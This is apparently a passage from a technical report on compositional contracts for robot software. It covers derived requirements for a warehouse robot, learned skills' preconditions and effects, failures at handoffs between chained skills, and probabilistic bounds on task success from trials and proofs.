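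They had searched for this setting, so the 6 failures in 22 episodes don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary operation. The design chosen under the derived requirement ran only four episodes there, and a design that fails 6 times in 22 would pass all four about 28% of the time. The distances are better evidence, because the chosen design never came closer than 1.42 m.

The last row of the table describes a controller that Damera and colleagues deliberately wrote to follow the mission-only requirement literally. It turned at 1.9 rad/s and braked on the reported distance with an allowance of only 0.20 m. An early version of the mission-only tests accepted it. No language model produced this controller, so it shows how much the requirement permits, not what a model is likely to write.

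Another test isolated localization's turning limit with a controller that spins at 1.2 rad/s and then holds still before the dock. The controller passed every scenario of the mission-only tests but failed every scenario under the derived requirement because of that limit. On the full simulator, the spin triggered a lock in the localization component at the next stop in all 9 episodes. The position estimate then placed the robot at the dock and the mission reported success, although the robot was 0.26 m away. The reference controller docked correctly from the same starting conditions.

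### How far the comparison reaches

These results all come from one simulated robot on one route, with one worker to avoid. The controller results also involve choosing a component, not writing one, because the model never produced a controller or governor that passed. The model did better when Damera and colleagues kept the controller fixed and made perception the missing part. The quotient then required reports at most 0.40 s old, with an error of at most 0.30 m. The model wrote code to match detected people to the laser scan, and with this code the robot met its requirements in all 30 live episodes. Perception code written to the mission-only requirement fell behind under load, and the robot never docked.

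They did not test whether a stronger model could write the controller. Stronger models also struggle to repair code from failure reports. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models 61 programming tasks whose requirements grew in stages. When a stage failed its checks, the models fully corrected it within two rounds in only 15.4% of cases. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1% of the tasks.

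The result of the plain-language task complicates the case for C-BASE. The task described the mission and every neighbour's bounds in words, including the turning limits, and left the margins to the model. The model chose a design that was safe at the contracts' limits and passed all 30 ordinary episodes. In 9 of them it fell short of the derived requirement's stricter margins, but the mission does not require those margins. Much of the benefit may therefore come from listing the neighbours' assumptions in any form. However, this was a single choice, and the tests used to accept it already set the neighbours to their worst permitted values.

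*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison on ordinary software. It used 303 repair tasks, each with an extra constraint based on real code reviews, such as leaving an existing interface unchanged. A hidden test checked the constraint separately from the repair. Stating the constraint in the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.5's working repairs that respected it from 54.6% to 70.5%. Across four models, however, 221 of 644 working repairs still broke a constraint stated in the prompt. A turning limit stated in plain words would therefore also need a test to check it.

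By changing one neighbour's contract at a time, Damera and colleagues found that tightening the quotient also has a drawback. They used the 288 governors without memory and an earlier set of 98 scenarios.

| Change | Safe designs | Admitted by the quotient | Admitted by the derived requirement | Admitted by the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
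| Perception reports up to 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Localization error at rest up to 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

In every case, the quotient admitted exactly as many designs as were safe, while the derived requirement admitted at most half of them. With slower perception, the derived requirement admitted none of the 12 safe designs. By the margin formula, the reported clearance that a stationary robot needs rises from about 1.4 m to about 2.0 m, and each of the 288 governors failed to meet this stricter requirement somewhere. An engineer who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the robot needs a faster camera. With the coarser localization, no design is safe because the position error is twice the docking tolerance, but the mission-only requirement still admitted 120 designs.

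### Assumptions that nobody declared

The quotient passes on only what the neighbours' contracts contain. If perception's contract had left out its turning limit, the derived requirement would have left it out too, and every refinement check would still have passed.

Damera and colleagues had to find many of the conditions by experiment. Trial runs before the study led them to change four bounds and repair perception's camera projection. For example, they first gave localization a single bound on its heading error, but the estimate lagged by up to 0.229 rad while the robot turned on the spot, so the bound now applies only at rest. The laser scanner sometimes dropped a scan, which they learned only when the model's perception code first ran on the full simulator. They added the fault to the tests, and the model rewrote its code. The system's contract also assumes that the worker crosses the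 route only once, so it does not protect a worker who turns round and comes back.

Faults between components are common in real robot software. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, searched 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects built on ROS, the most widely used open-source framework for robots. They confirmed 364 that arose where components interact with each other, with the hardware or with the surroundings. In 19% of a sample of 121, developers had set up the connections between components wrongly. A typo in the name of a data channel can leave a component without input. A contract about speeds and distances does not cover this fault unless it also requires the data to arrive.

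To study which assumptions researchers write down, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime checking of cyber-physical systems. More than half of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned the mathematical model of the system. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, the source of two of the warehouse robot's three turning limits. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. One paper includes the kind of assumption that is usually missing, a statement of how many measurements may be lost in any window of a given length.

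Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states, which makes them hard to reuse. They also found that papers often express random disturbances as fixed worst-case bounds, with no probability. C-BASE also gives no probability when it sets a limit just above the largest measured value, such as 1.5 m/s for a limb that reached 1.385 m/s.

The survey's search favoured papers on modelling and verification, and it left out work on human interaction, scheduling and security. The counts cover only the assumptions that papers state, and authors may omit some for lack of space. Some assumptions labelled as modelling may belong under sensing, because the modelling label is broad.

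Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though many of the systems contained one. Most papers treated the network as a mathematical model, such as a smooth function, and rarely stated anything about its architecture or how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly. If the fixed neighbour were a learned skill whose contract omitted these conditions, the quotient could not pass them on.

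## How a learned skill acquires preconditions and effects

A learned skill starts with no written contract. The states it can start from, roughly those in its training demonstrations, act as an assumption, and the states it tends to stop in act as a guarantee. Both exist only in the network's weights, where a planner cannot read them.

Suppose the gripper was above the pot's handle in all of the place skill's demonstrations. The grasp skill sometimes takes the handle from below, which lifts the pot just as well. But when the place skill then lowers the pot, the fingers reach the table first and the soup spills. In the soup robot's table of contracts, the place skill assumes that the pot is in the gripper and the table has clear space. Both conditions held, so the skill broke its contract as written, but the contract is wrong because the skill never worked from every state in which the pot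 is in the gripper.

### The rule for chaining skills

Let E₁ be the set of states in which the grasp skill can stop, and S₂ the set of states from which the place skill succeeds. The two skills chain if

E₁ ⊆ S₂

Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek used this rule in 1999 for a robot that batted a ball with a flat paddle until the ball came to rest at a chosen spot. An obstacle divided the workspace, so the robot had to let go of the ball for a while to get it past. Each controller drove the ball from a wide region of starting states to a small goal region. One controller "prepared" a second if the first's goal region lay inside the second's starting region. The researchers could estimate these regions because they had designed the controllers and had equations for the ball's motion.

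In the same year, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined a similar object for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Their "option" is a policy with a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. Since the STRIPS planner of 1971, planners have described each action by its preconditions and effects, which engineers usually write by hand.

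Writing the sets as predicates turns one inclusion into three. Let Eff₁ be the states in which the grasp skill's listed effects hold, and Pre₂ the states that meet the place skill's listed precondition. Then the skills chain if

E₁ ⊆ Eff₁ ⊆ Pre₂ ⊆ S₂

A planner checks only the middle inclusion, by comparing the grasp's listed effects with the place skill's listed preconditions. It also counts facts that were true before the grasp, assuming the grasp did not change them. The other two inclusions depend on how the robot behaves. E₁ ⊆ Eff₁ fails if the grasp skill can stop without the pot in the gripper. Pre₂ ⊆ S₂ fails if the precondition omits something the place skill needs, such as a grip from above. Learned skills succeed only with some probability, so both inclusions can hold only most of the time.

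### Inventing predicates from trial runs

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, learn preconditions and effects for skills that they treat as black boxes. The robot can run a skill and see whether it succeeded, but knows nothing else about it. The predicates come from GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text. SkillWrapper starts without any predicates and repeats four steps:

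1. GPT-5 proposes sequences of skill calls. SkillWrapper picks one that should produce both successes and failures, and that includes pairs of skills the robot has rarely run back to back. The robot runs it and stores the state before and after each skill as images.
2. SkillWrapper looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that the current predicates cannot tell apart. Either both starting states meet the precondition, or both runs caused the same change in the predicates.
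3. GPT-5 sees such a pair and proposes a predicate that separates them. For the pot, this could be "gripper above the handle". GPT-5 then judges from the images where the predicate holds, and SkillWrapper keeps it if the resulting model explains enough of all the stored runs.
4. SkillWrapper groups the successful runs of each skill by the change they caused. That change becomes the effect. The predicates that were true at the start of every run in the group become the precondition.

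If one successful placement started with a full pot and another with an empty one, the precondition excludes "pot is full" but still includes "pot in the gripper".

Yang and colleagues call the learned model correct if, for every skill, it predicts exactly the states from which the skill succeeds and the states that result, which makes Pre₂ equal to S₂. They call it sound if every plan it allows correctly predicts what happens when the robot runs the skills, and complete if every sequence of skills that would work has a matching plan. They prove that a correct model is both sound and complete, leaving aside plans in which a skill has several possible effects and the model cannot predict which one will occur.

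Nothing ensures that the learned model is correct, so two further theorems cover what the trial runs can establish. By the first, once SkillWrapper has resolved every contradictory pair, the model agrees with every run the robot has made. The second concerns the model's average error. In its simplest form, after K episodes the probability that this error exceeds ε is at most

|H| · e^(−Kε)

where |H| is the number of models the learner could have chosen from. Twenty yes-or-no choices about which predicates belong in which list already give about a million models. Holding the average error to 5% with 95% confidence would then take about 340 episodes. In the experiments, a two-armed robot ran the loop for only five rounds, though that was enough to overtake every method without expert help.

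The second theorem also assumes that GPT-5 labels every predicate correctly, and the framework assumes that a skill always ends the same way when started from the same state. The theorem's bound, like those from repeated trials, applies only to kitchens similar to the ones the robot explored.

The experiments test soundness with problems that have no solution, since a sound model should yield no plan for them. In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper found no plan for any of them. It solved 74% of the short solvable problems and 40% of the long ones, compared with 81% and 58% for preconditions and effects written by an expert. When GPT-5 invented predicates from all the images in batches, without contradictory pairs to compare, the rates were 23% and 2%. A weak model can also pass the test of impossible problems. A version that explored at random found no plan for any of them, but it solved only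 4% of the short solvable problems. On a real arm, SkillWrapper found no plan for 67% of the impossible problems and produced plans that could not work for the rest. The expert's model found no plan for 47% of them.

### Generating effects together with actions

The skills in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that predict their own effects are called PACTS, short for Predicate-Action Skills. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. For each of the next few time steps, the network outputs the arm's movement and a confidence between 0 and 1 that each predicate will be true at that step. It generates the movements and confidences together, as one vector, by refining random noise in stages. If a grasp could go to the left or right of an obstacle, the predicted outcomes should therefore match the side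 that the movement takes.

PACTS does not find the preconditions and effects, which a person writes for the planner in advance. The network learns to judge when the predicates in those lists are true. The planning loop works as follows:

1. The planner takes the current predicate values and the goal, and returns a sequence of skills.
2. The first skill in the sequence generates movements and predicted predicate values from the current camera images.
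3. The robot carries out the first movement or a short run of them. Any predicate with a predicted value above 0.5 for the next step counts as true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the skill's listed effects count as true or the skill reaches another stopping condition. The planner then plans again from the new values.

Quartey and colleagues tested PACTS on three simulated tasks and one real one. In PushBarrier, a robot presses a button to open a barrier and pushes two blocks into place. They trained one network for the whole task and compared PACTS with alternatives under four combinations of training method and network type. PACTS earned the highest reward in all four. In the best combination, it earned a reward of 1.00 with 94% predicate accuracy, while separate networks for movements and predicates earned 0.83 with 79% accuracy.

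On the other simulated tasks, a kitchen task and making coffee, PACTS had better predicate accuracy in two of the four combinations but a lower reward in three. Each reward figure comes from only seven runs. The real-world task was to pack four coloured cubes into a container, with a separate network for each cube so that the planner could also pack only the red and yellow ones. The paper gives no success rate for this task.

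They also don't give one for new sequences of skills in PushBarrier, the result that matters most for contracts. They show a run in which someone closes the barrier while the robot is pushing a block. The predicted values change, the planner puts the button press back into the plan, and the robot finishes.

### Correcting a language model's proposal by trial and error

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the contracts before they are tested. It uses no robot, only Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and crafts tools. The language model reads the game's manual, proposes skills and their effects, and then states each skill's preconditions in terms of other skills' effects. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, might require wood, stone and a nearby table. A filter removes skills whose preconditions cannot be met and skills that add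 nothing new.

A planner then combines the skills already learned to reach a state that meets the new skill's precondition, and reinforcement learning trains the new skill from there. After the first successes, the language model compares its proposed contract with the recorded runs. If it changes the contract, training of that skill restarts.

The records have to cover whole runs. Suppose an iron pickaxe needs three pieces of iron, but the contract lists two. Most attempts fail, but in a few the player happens to find a third piece nearby and succeeds. The start and end states of those runs alone would seem to confirm that two pieces are enough.

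The language model overestimated almost every requirement for collecting a diamond, listing 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Players with the corrected contracts collected a diamond in 88% of runs, against 67% with the original ones. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game so that a table required three pieces of wood, success with the outdated contract fell to 0.7%, and rerunning the correction brought it back to 87%. BLADE, which Weiyu Liu and colleagues published in 2024, also uses a language model to write preconditions and effects, but it works from recorded demonstrations annotated in words, without new trials.

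SCALAR also changes the skills to fit each other. During training, a skill earns credit for the success of the skills after it. In an example from Zabounidis and colleagues, a skill for collecting iron learns not to rush at the ore when this would leave the player weak and next to an enemy. The predicate "has iron" would be true either way. In terms of the chaining rule, training shrinks E₁ until it fits inside S₂, even where no predicate describes the difference. However, earlier skills keep changing while later ones train, so a contract that was accurate at first may no longer describe the skill.

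A corrected precondition lists what a skill needs, which may not be enough to make success likely. A player can reach the dungeon without fighting, so the corrected contracts never listed fighting as a requirement. SCALAR's players entered the dungeon in 58% of runs, compared with 97% for the best ordinary method, whose players had learned to fight along the way.

| | Who chooses the predicates | Where preconditions and effects come from | What decides that a predicate is true |
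|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | GPT-5 | the robot's trial runs | GPT-5, from images |
| PACTS | a person | a person | the network that moves the arm |
| SCALAR | a person | a language model, corrected by successful runs | the game's internal state |

The last column shows why SCALAR is hard to apply in a kitchen. A game's state includes exactly how much iron the player has, but a robot has to estimate from images whether the pot is in its gripper.

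### Failures at the handoff

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the programs that language models write for robots and identifies the handoff between learned skills as a new point of failure. Many of these skills are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The survey's main evidence comes from *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, in which Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained such models for household skills in a simulator and tested the same networks in two ways.

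In the first test, each skill started from the simulator state at which a recorded demonstration of it began. From these states, picking up an object succeeded in 28 of 29 trials, placing one on a surface in 6 of 6, and moving to an object in 27 of 35. Then a language-model agent chained the skills to attempt ten household tasks, with each skill starting wherever the last one had stopped. The robot completed an average of 19.5% of a task's reference plan, from half the steps for turning on a radio to none for hiding Easter eggs.

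Some of this drop would happen even if every handoff were clean, because small failure rates compound. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated trials. At that rate, a twelve-step chain that ended at its first failure would complete about 44% of its steps on average. The agent could also retry, so 19.5% is far below what isolated failures would explain. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because one person scored the chained runs from video and gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference.

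In one round of ten runs, Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by cause, based on a separate vision-language model's judgements of the camera images.

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The grasp did not close or hold | 31 |
| The robot reached a handle, switch or button but did not operate it | 15 |
| The object ended up in the wrong position | 12 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong object | 37 |
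| The robot stopped too far from the object to reach it | 35 |

Only the last row directly describes a skill ending in a state from which the next cannot start. Rui and colleagues attribute all the failures to unfamiliar starting states, because the same networks do well from clean ones. The decisive test would be to restore a clean state during a chained run and see whether the next skill works, but their setup did not allow this.

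One experiment tested the effect of a better contract on its own. At first, a move counted as complete when the robot had reached the right area. The contract was then changed to require the object to be within arm's reach, which is what the grasp skill needs. The check caught 35 moves that ended too far away, up from 23, and the robot made 25 more attempts to move. It completed one of the ten tasks, up from none. A stricter condition can detect a bad handoff, but the robot also needs a skill that can repair it.

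*Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) describes an agent that explores each part of a task separately and records plain-language conditions for the boundaries between skills. One kind of condition describes the state the next skill needs. Opening a drawer, for example, leaves the gripper rotated, so the agent turns it back before the next reach. Another kind restricts how the current skill may finish, such as by requiring a grasp of the drawer handle that lets the robot close the drawer later. A model checks the conditions against live camera images.

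On 26 long kitchen tasks in simulation, BATON completed 63.5%, while an earlier agent with the same learned skill, language model and exploration budget completed 23.1%. Removing any one of BATON's three kinds of condition lowered task success by 39% on average. The two kinds that apply between skills mattered more than the third, which checks that the scene is ready before the learned skill takes over. On a real arm, with 20 trials on each of two tasks, BATON completed 47.5% against 27.5%.

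BATON attaches conditions to pairs of skills. Xu and colleagues argue that the earlier skill determines what is left over and the later skill determines which of it matters. Pairwise conditions weaken a main benefit of contracts, that an engineer can add a skill by checking it against one written condition. A library of 20 skills has up to 400 ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself, although each pair's condition has to be worked out only once and can be reused in every task that contains the pair. The survey still lists a checked contract for each learned skill as an open problem.

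### What the predicates leave out

A single predicate can omit details that matter to the next skill, such as grip angle. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine grasping policies all succeeded at the grasp about 95% of the time, but their success on the next subtask ranged from 0% to 78%. A planner would list the same effect for all nine, "object in the gripper". Even the readiness conditions that Rui and colleagues propose for future work have this gap. Their template for placing an object in a container requires that the robot holds the object, that the container is within reach and that its opening looks usable, but it does not specify how the robot holds the object.

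SkillWrapper can discover the missing condition because it invents new predicates when its current ones fail to explain a result. Yang and colleagues observe that most of their predicates arose from preconditions, since an effect usually matters only if some other skill depends on it. However, SkillWrapper can learn "gripper above the handle" only after the robot has failed to place a pot that it held from below, and only if the difference is visible in the image.

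Clutter is harder to capture in a precondition because SkillWrapper keeps a predicate only if it involves at least one of the objects named in the skill call. For "place the pot on the table", the precondition can reflect a pan in the way only through a predicate about the pot or the table, such as "the table has room for the pot". There may be no such predicate for a cup that the arm will hit as it moves to the table.

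PACTS requires a person to think of every predicate in advance, and Quartey and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen predicates make planning brittle. SCALAR's predicates omit the player's health and the position of enemies, so it relies on joint training to cover them. Gripper pose is the easiest case for a robot because its joint sensors measure the pose directly. If trials showed the limits on wrist angle, an engineer could write them as an ordinary numerical assumption, without a learned predicate.

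### A skill's report of its own success

Even a complete precondition is useful only if its predicates are actually true, and in PACTS the skill itself predicts whether they are. The network predicts the predicate values for the next step before the camera has recorded that step, and the loop ends the skill as soon as those values include its effects. One wrong value above 0.5 can therefore end a grasp early, and if the wrong predicate is the last one in the goal, the robot stops with the task unfinished. New images correct the prediction only while the loop is running.

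In simulation, Quartey and colleagues found that the predicted values closely matched the true ones over each stretch of movement, and were much better than guesses based on how often each predicate is true. This suggests that the predictions follow what the robot does. However, these results average over all predicates and time steps, while a handoff depends on the moment when the skill stops. If a skill closed its gripper beside the handle but predicted "pot in the gripper", the error would barely affect the average.

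A skill's errors in acting and in predicting its own success are also likely to be correlated. If a reflection makes the handle appear 3 cm from its true position, the image that makes the network miss the handle is also an input to its prediction of success. The skill's report of success is therefore weak evidence for E₁ ⊆ Eff₁ in the runs where the inclusion fails.

A separate judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two of the researchers working with Rui reviewed the vision-language model's rejections and agreed with 20 of 21. Their review did not measure how often the model accepts a failed skill, which is the more dangerous error at a handoff. The survey cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 such detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in judging whether a manipulation had worked, where guessing would score 0.5. SkillWrapper also depends on a model's interpretation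 of images for every predicate it learns from.

*Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) describes a robot that counts a subtask as complete only when updated 3D object positions meet thresholds for the intended result, which the policy does not learn. The check is separate from the network that moves the robot, but both use the same record of where the objects are.

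## How probable a guarantee is after several learned skills

A grasp skill that sometimes drops the pot cannot implement a strict contract, but a kitchen robot can still use it if the engineers know how often it fails and how those failures accumulate over a whole task.

### Contracts with a probability

A probabilistic contract adds a number p and a probability distribution to the assumption and the guarantee. When runs are drawn from that distribution, at least a fraction p of those that satisfy the assumption must meet the guarantee. For the grasp skill, the distribution might cover the pots, stoves and lighting of a hundred test kitchens. The contract could require the robot to lift the pot in at least 95% of the runs in which the handle estimate stays accurate to within 1 cm.

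*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) puts the probability distribution of the random inputs in the contract, separate from the component. A customer can then tell a supplier how those inputs will behave and ask for a part that works in, for example, 90% of runs. If an input has no distribution, the part has to cope with any value it takes.

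A looser definition also counts a run as satisfying the contract when the assumption is false. Suppose the handle estimate is good in only 10% of runs, and the skill drops the pot in half of those. Under the looser definition, the skill satisfies its contract in 95% of runs, although it succeeds in only 50% of the runs with a good estimate.

### Adding failures or multiplying successes

Suppose that bringing the soup to the table takes five skills, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. The task fails only if at least one skill fails, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If qᵢ is the failure probability of skill i, then

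P(all five succeed) ≥ 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅)

If five skills each succeed with probability 95%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 75% that all five succeed. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.95⁵, or about 77%, but if they were measured in separate tests, multiplying them assumes that the skills fail independently.

| Skills in the chain | 95% each, union bound | 95% each, multiplied | 99% each, union bound | 99% each, multiplied |
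|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 80% | 82% |

The task's true success rate is 75% if no two skills fail in the same kitchen, for example if dim light in some kitchens makes only the grasp skill fail and wet tables in others make only the place skill fail. If all five skills fail in the same 5% of kitchens, the task succeeds 95% of the time. The five separate success rates are the same in both cases, so they don't determine how often the task succeeds.

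Both calculations are valid only if each 95% describes the skill when it starts from the states that the previous skill leaves behind. The place skill's figure must come from trials with pots held the way the grasp skill holds them. If a person put the pot in the gripper for every trial, neither 75% nor 77% applies. This is the probabilistic form of the chaining rule. When Rui and colleagues chained household skills, the skills succeeded far less often than they had in isolation.

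If engineers measure each skill on the states that earlier successes leave behind, the product of the skills' success probabilities is exactly the probability that they all succeed, even if their failures are related. This is because the probability that two skills both succeed is always the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. Engineers assume independence only when they replace that second probability with one from a separate test.

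Delahaye and Caillaud's theorem for multiplying probabilities has a matching restriction. It applies when the two components have separate random inputs, and it excludes a random input that the other component controls, such as a skill's starting state. Their workaround treats that input as unpredictable, so the place skill would have to work with any grip it receives.

### Failures that come together

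Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption on language-model agents. In 18,000 runs scored by ordinary code, one agent handed its work on retail or financial tasks to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which either failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from a different company did not weaken it further. The experiment did not involve robots, but robot skills that share a vision network could plausibly fail on the same inputs too.

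When the skills in a chain tend to fail in the same runs, more of the other runs succeed, so multiplying the skills' success rates understates the chain's reliability. Coinciding failures are dangerous for backups, because multiplying the failure rates then overstates how reliable the backups are. For example, if two checkers each miss 5% of bad grasps, multiplying suggests that both miss the same bad grasp 0.25% of the time, but if they always miss the same ones, the figure is 5%.

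Engineers can measure how often stages succeed together, instead of assuming that the stages are independent or assuming nothing about how they are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted the successes of each stage and each pair of stages in 717 runs of a four-stage system. From these counts, they could guarantee that all four stages succeed together at least 24.6% of the time. Counting triples too raised this lower bound to 41.2%.

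In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose probabilistic contracts for any agent directed by a language model. They argue that safety needs three separate checks because the necessary information arrives at three different times. A user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything, an operational layer checks that the robot is certified for its surroundings, and a functional layer enforces limits on force and distance during motion. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

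Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms to check whether they need water. With success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, the union bound gives 77.0% and the plain product 78.7%. The chain rule gives 85.7%, assuming that early checks remove plans that would cause problems later, so that the second and third layers succeed on 94% and 96% of the plans that reach them. If the operational layer falls from 90% to 75%, the union bound drops to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

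Bensalem and colleagues chose these inputs as illustrations, and they are inconsistent with each other. The chain rule gives 85.7%, but a second exact formula, using their assumed rates of joint failure, gives 82.6% for the same quantity. The example shows how the arithmetic works and the harm one weak layer does, but it provides no evidence about how safe such a robot would be.

### What trials without a failure establish

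The 95% usually comes from trials. If a skill succeeds in all N independent trials, its failure probability is at most 1 − β^(1/N) with confidence 1 − β. This is because a skill that fails with probability q has a (1 − q)^N chance of succeeding every time. That chance is exactly β at q = 1 − β^(1/N) and smaller for any larger q.

The confidence describes how reliable the method is. If a skill's true failure rate is above some limit, a record with no failures that appears to rule out that rate will occur at most a fraction β of the time.

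At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after N trials without a failure is roughly 3/N, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. One drop in 30 trials raises the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

The number of trials must be fixed in advance. A skill that fails one time in ten will eventually produce 30 successes in a row, after about 226 trials on average, so a team that keeps testing until it sees such a run has learned very little. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a test that allows stopping at any time. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each run that the success rate is above a required level. The stake grows with successes and shrinks with failures, and the system passes when the stake reaches 20. If the next run's chance of success is never above the required level, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In their tests, the average number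 of runs needed to pass ranged from 15 with a well-chosen bet size to 404 with a poor one.

If all five soup skills succeed in 30 of 30 trials, each has a failure bound of 9.5%, and adding the bounds gives 47.5% for the task. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 25%, which leaves at least 75% confidence in the total. To keep 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 99% confidence, which raises the total to 71%.

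| Evidence, with no failures | Bound on the task's failure rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 skills, 30 trials each, 95% bounds added | 47.5% | at least 75% |
| The same trials, 99% bounds added | 71% | at least 95% |
| The same trials, analysed together | 10% | 95% |
| The whole task, 30 runs | 9.5% | 95% |

All four rows use 150 skill executions, counting each run of the whole task as five. Testing the whole task is far better than adding separate bounds, and it automatically starts each skill from the right states.

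Most of the loss comes from adding the separate failure limits. If the five failure probabilities summed to 10%, the chance of 150 successes in 150 trials would be below 5%, so the perfect record rules out a sum that large at 95% confidence. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two components, one that passed all six of its tests and one that passed all eight. At 90% confidence, combining separate limits guarantees that the pair works at least 41.7% of the time, while a joint limit guarantees at least 68.1%. The calculation assumes that the components fail independently. If any trials fail, computing the joint limit generally requires a numerical search, and Li shows that reporting the best value found so far can overstate the reliability.

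A skill's contract should include its record of trials, because calculating a joint limit for a chain requires the trial counts of every skill. A supplier who publishes only "fails at most 9.5% of the time" leaves out the counts needed for a useful bound on the chain.

Testing skills separately gives weaker bounds than testing whole tasks, but the results can be reused. A library of 20 skills needs 600 trials at 30 per skill, and a planner can form more than 1.8 million sequences of five different skills from it. Testing 100 of those sequences as whole tasks, at 30 trials each, would take 15,000 skill executions. However, a skill's trials must start from the states the previous skill leaves. If engineers have to test every ordered pair of different skills, the 20 skills need 11,400 trials, and reuse saves testing only for a robot with many tasks.

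Whole-task testing also covers only the conditions it samples. The unsafe warehouse controller that a language model chose had passed all 30 ordinary episodes. Language-model agents complicate the formula further because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, each step depends on the context before it. An engineer can therefore count independent runs as samples, but not the steps within a run.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

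A component proved correct adds nothing to the sum of failure probabilities. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such proofs with tests. The engineer describes the distribution of scenes in the Scenic programming language, divides the system into components and writes a contract for each.

An engineer can support a contract by simulating randomly drawn scenes, from which the tool computes a lower bound on the success probability, even when some trials fail. A proof accepted by the proof checker Lean counts as probability 1. The engineer can also assume that a contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, for example based on a manufacturer's specification. When the tool composes two contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂, the result has probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, by the union bound, and confidence c₁c₂.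 Multiplying the confidences assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

The main gain comes from separating the scenes a proof covers from those that need simulation. In the first case study, a car has to brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera module, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. These scenes make up 35% of the distribution and need no simulation, so they ran all their tests on the other 65%.

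| Case study | Scenes covered without simulation | Bound after 8 hours, with the split | Bound after 8 hours, testing everything | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% | 99.9% |

In the braking case, 15 minutes of simulation with the split gave a better bound than 8 hours without it. In the drone case, the bound on failure fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. Writing the braking proofs by hand took significant time, while Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Because Lean checks every proof, a language model can write the proofs without weakening the result.

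The result still depends on the engineer's assumptions. In the braking case, Vin and colleagues assumed the sensor guarantees and a 99% chance that full braking slows the car as expected. They simulated the learned camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so the study did not test how a real network fails. The bounds also apply only to the simulated system, and they leave the gap to real vehicles for future work. For the soup robot, the method would be most useful for parts such as a speed limiter in the arm, which an engineer can prove correct and remove from the sum.

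### Training skills to a required bound

A designer can also set the required probability before training a skill. The method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary et al., 2023) starts from a target for the whole task, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.95. It divides the task into subtasks with entry and exit conditions, and assigns each one a minimum probability of reaching its exit from its entry. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each subtask. If every policy meets its minimum, the whole task meets the target. If some policies fall short, an optimisation step revises the minimums based on what the policies have achieved, and training continues.

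For a sequence of five skills to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill must succeed about 99.0% of the time if the requirement is split equally. If the place skill never gets beyond 97%, the other four must each reach 99.5%. Showing that a skill reaches even 99% takes 299 trials without a failure.

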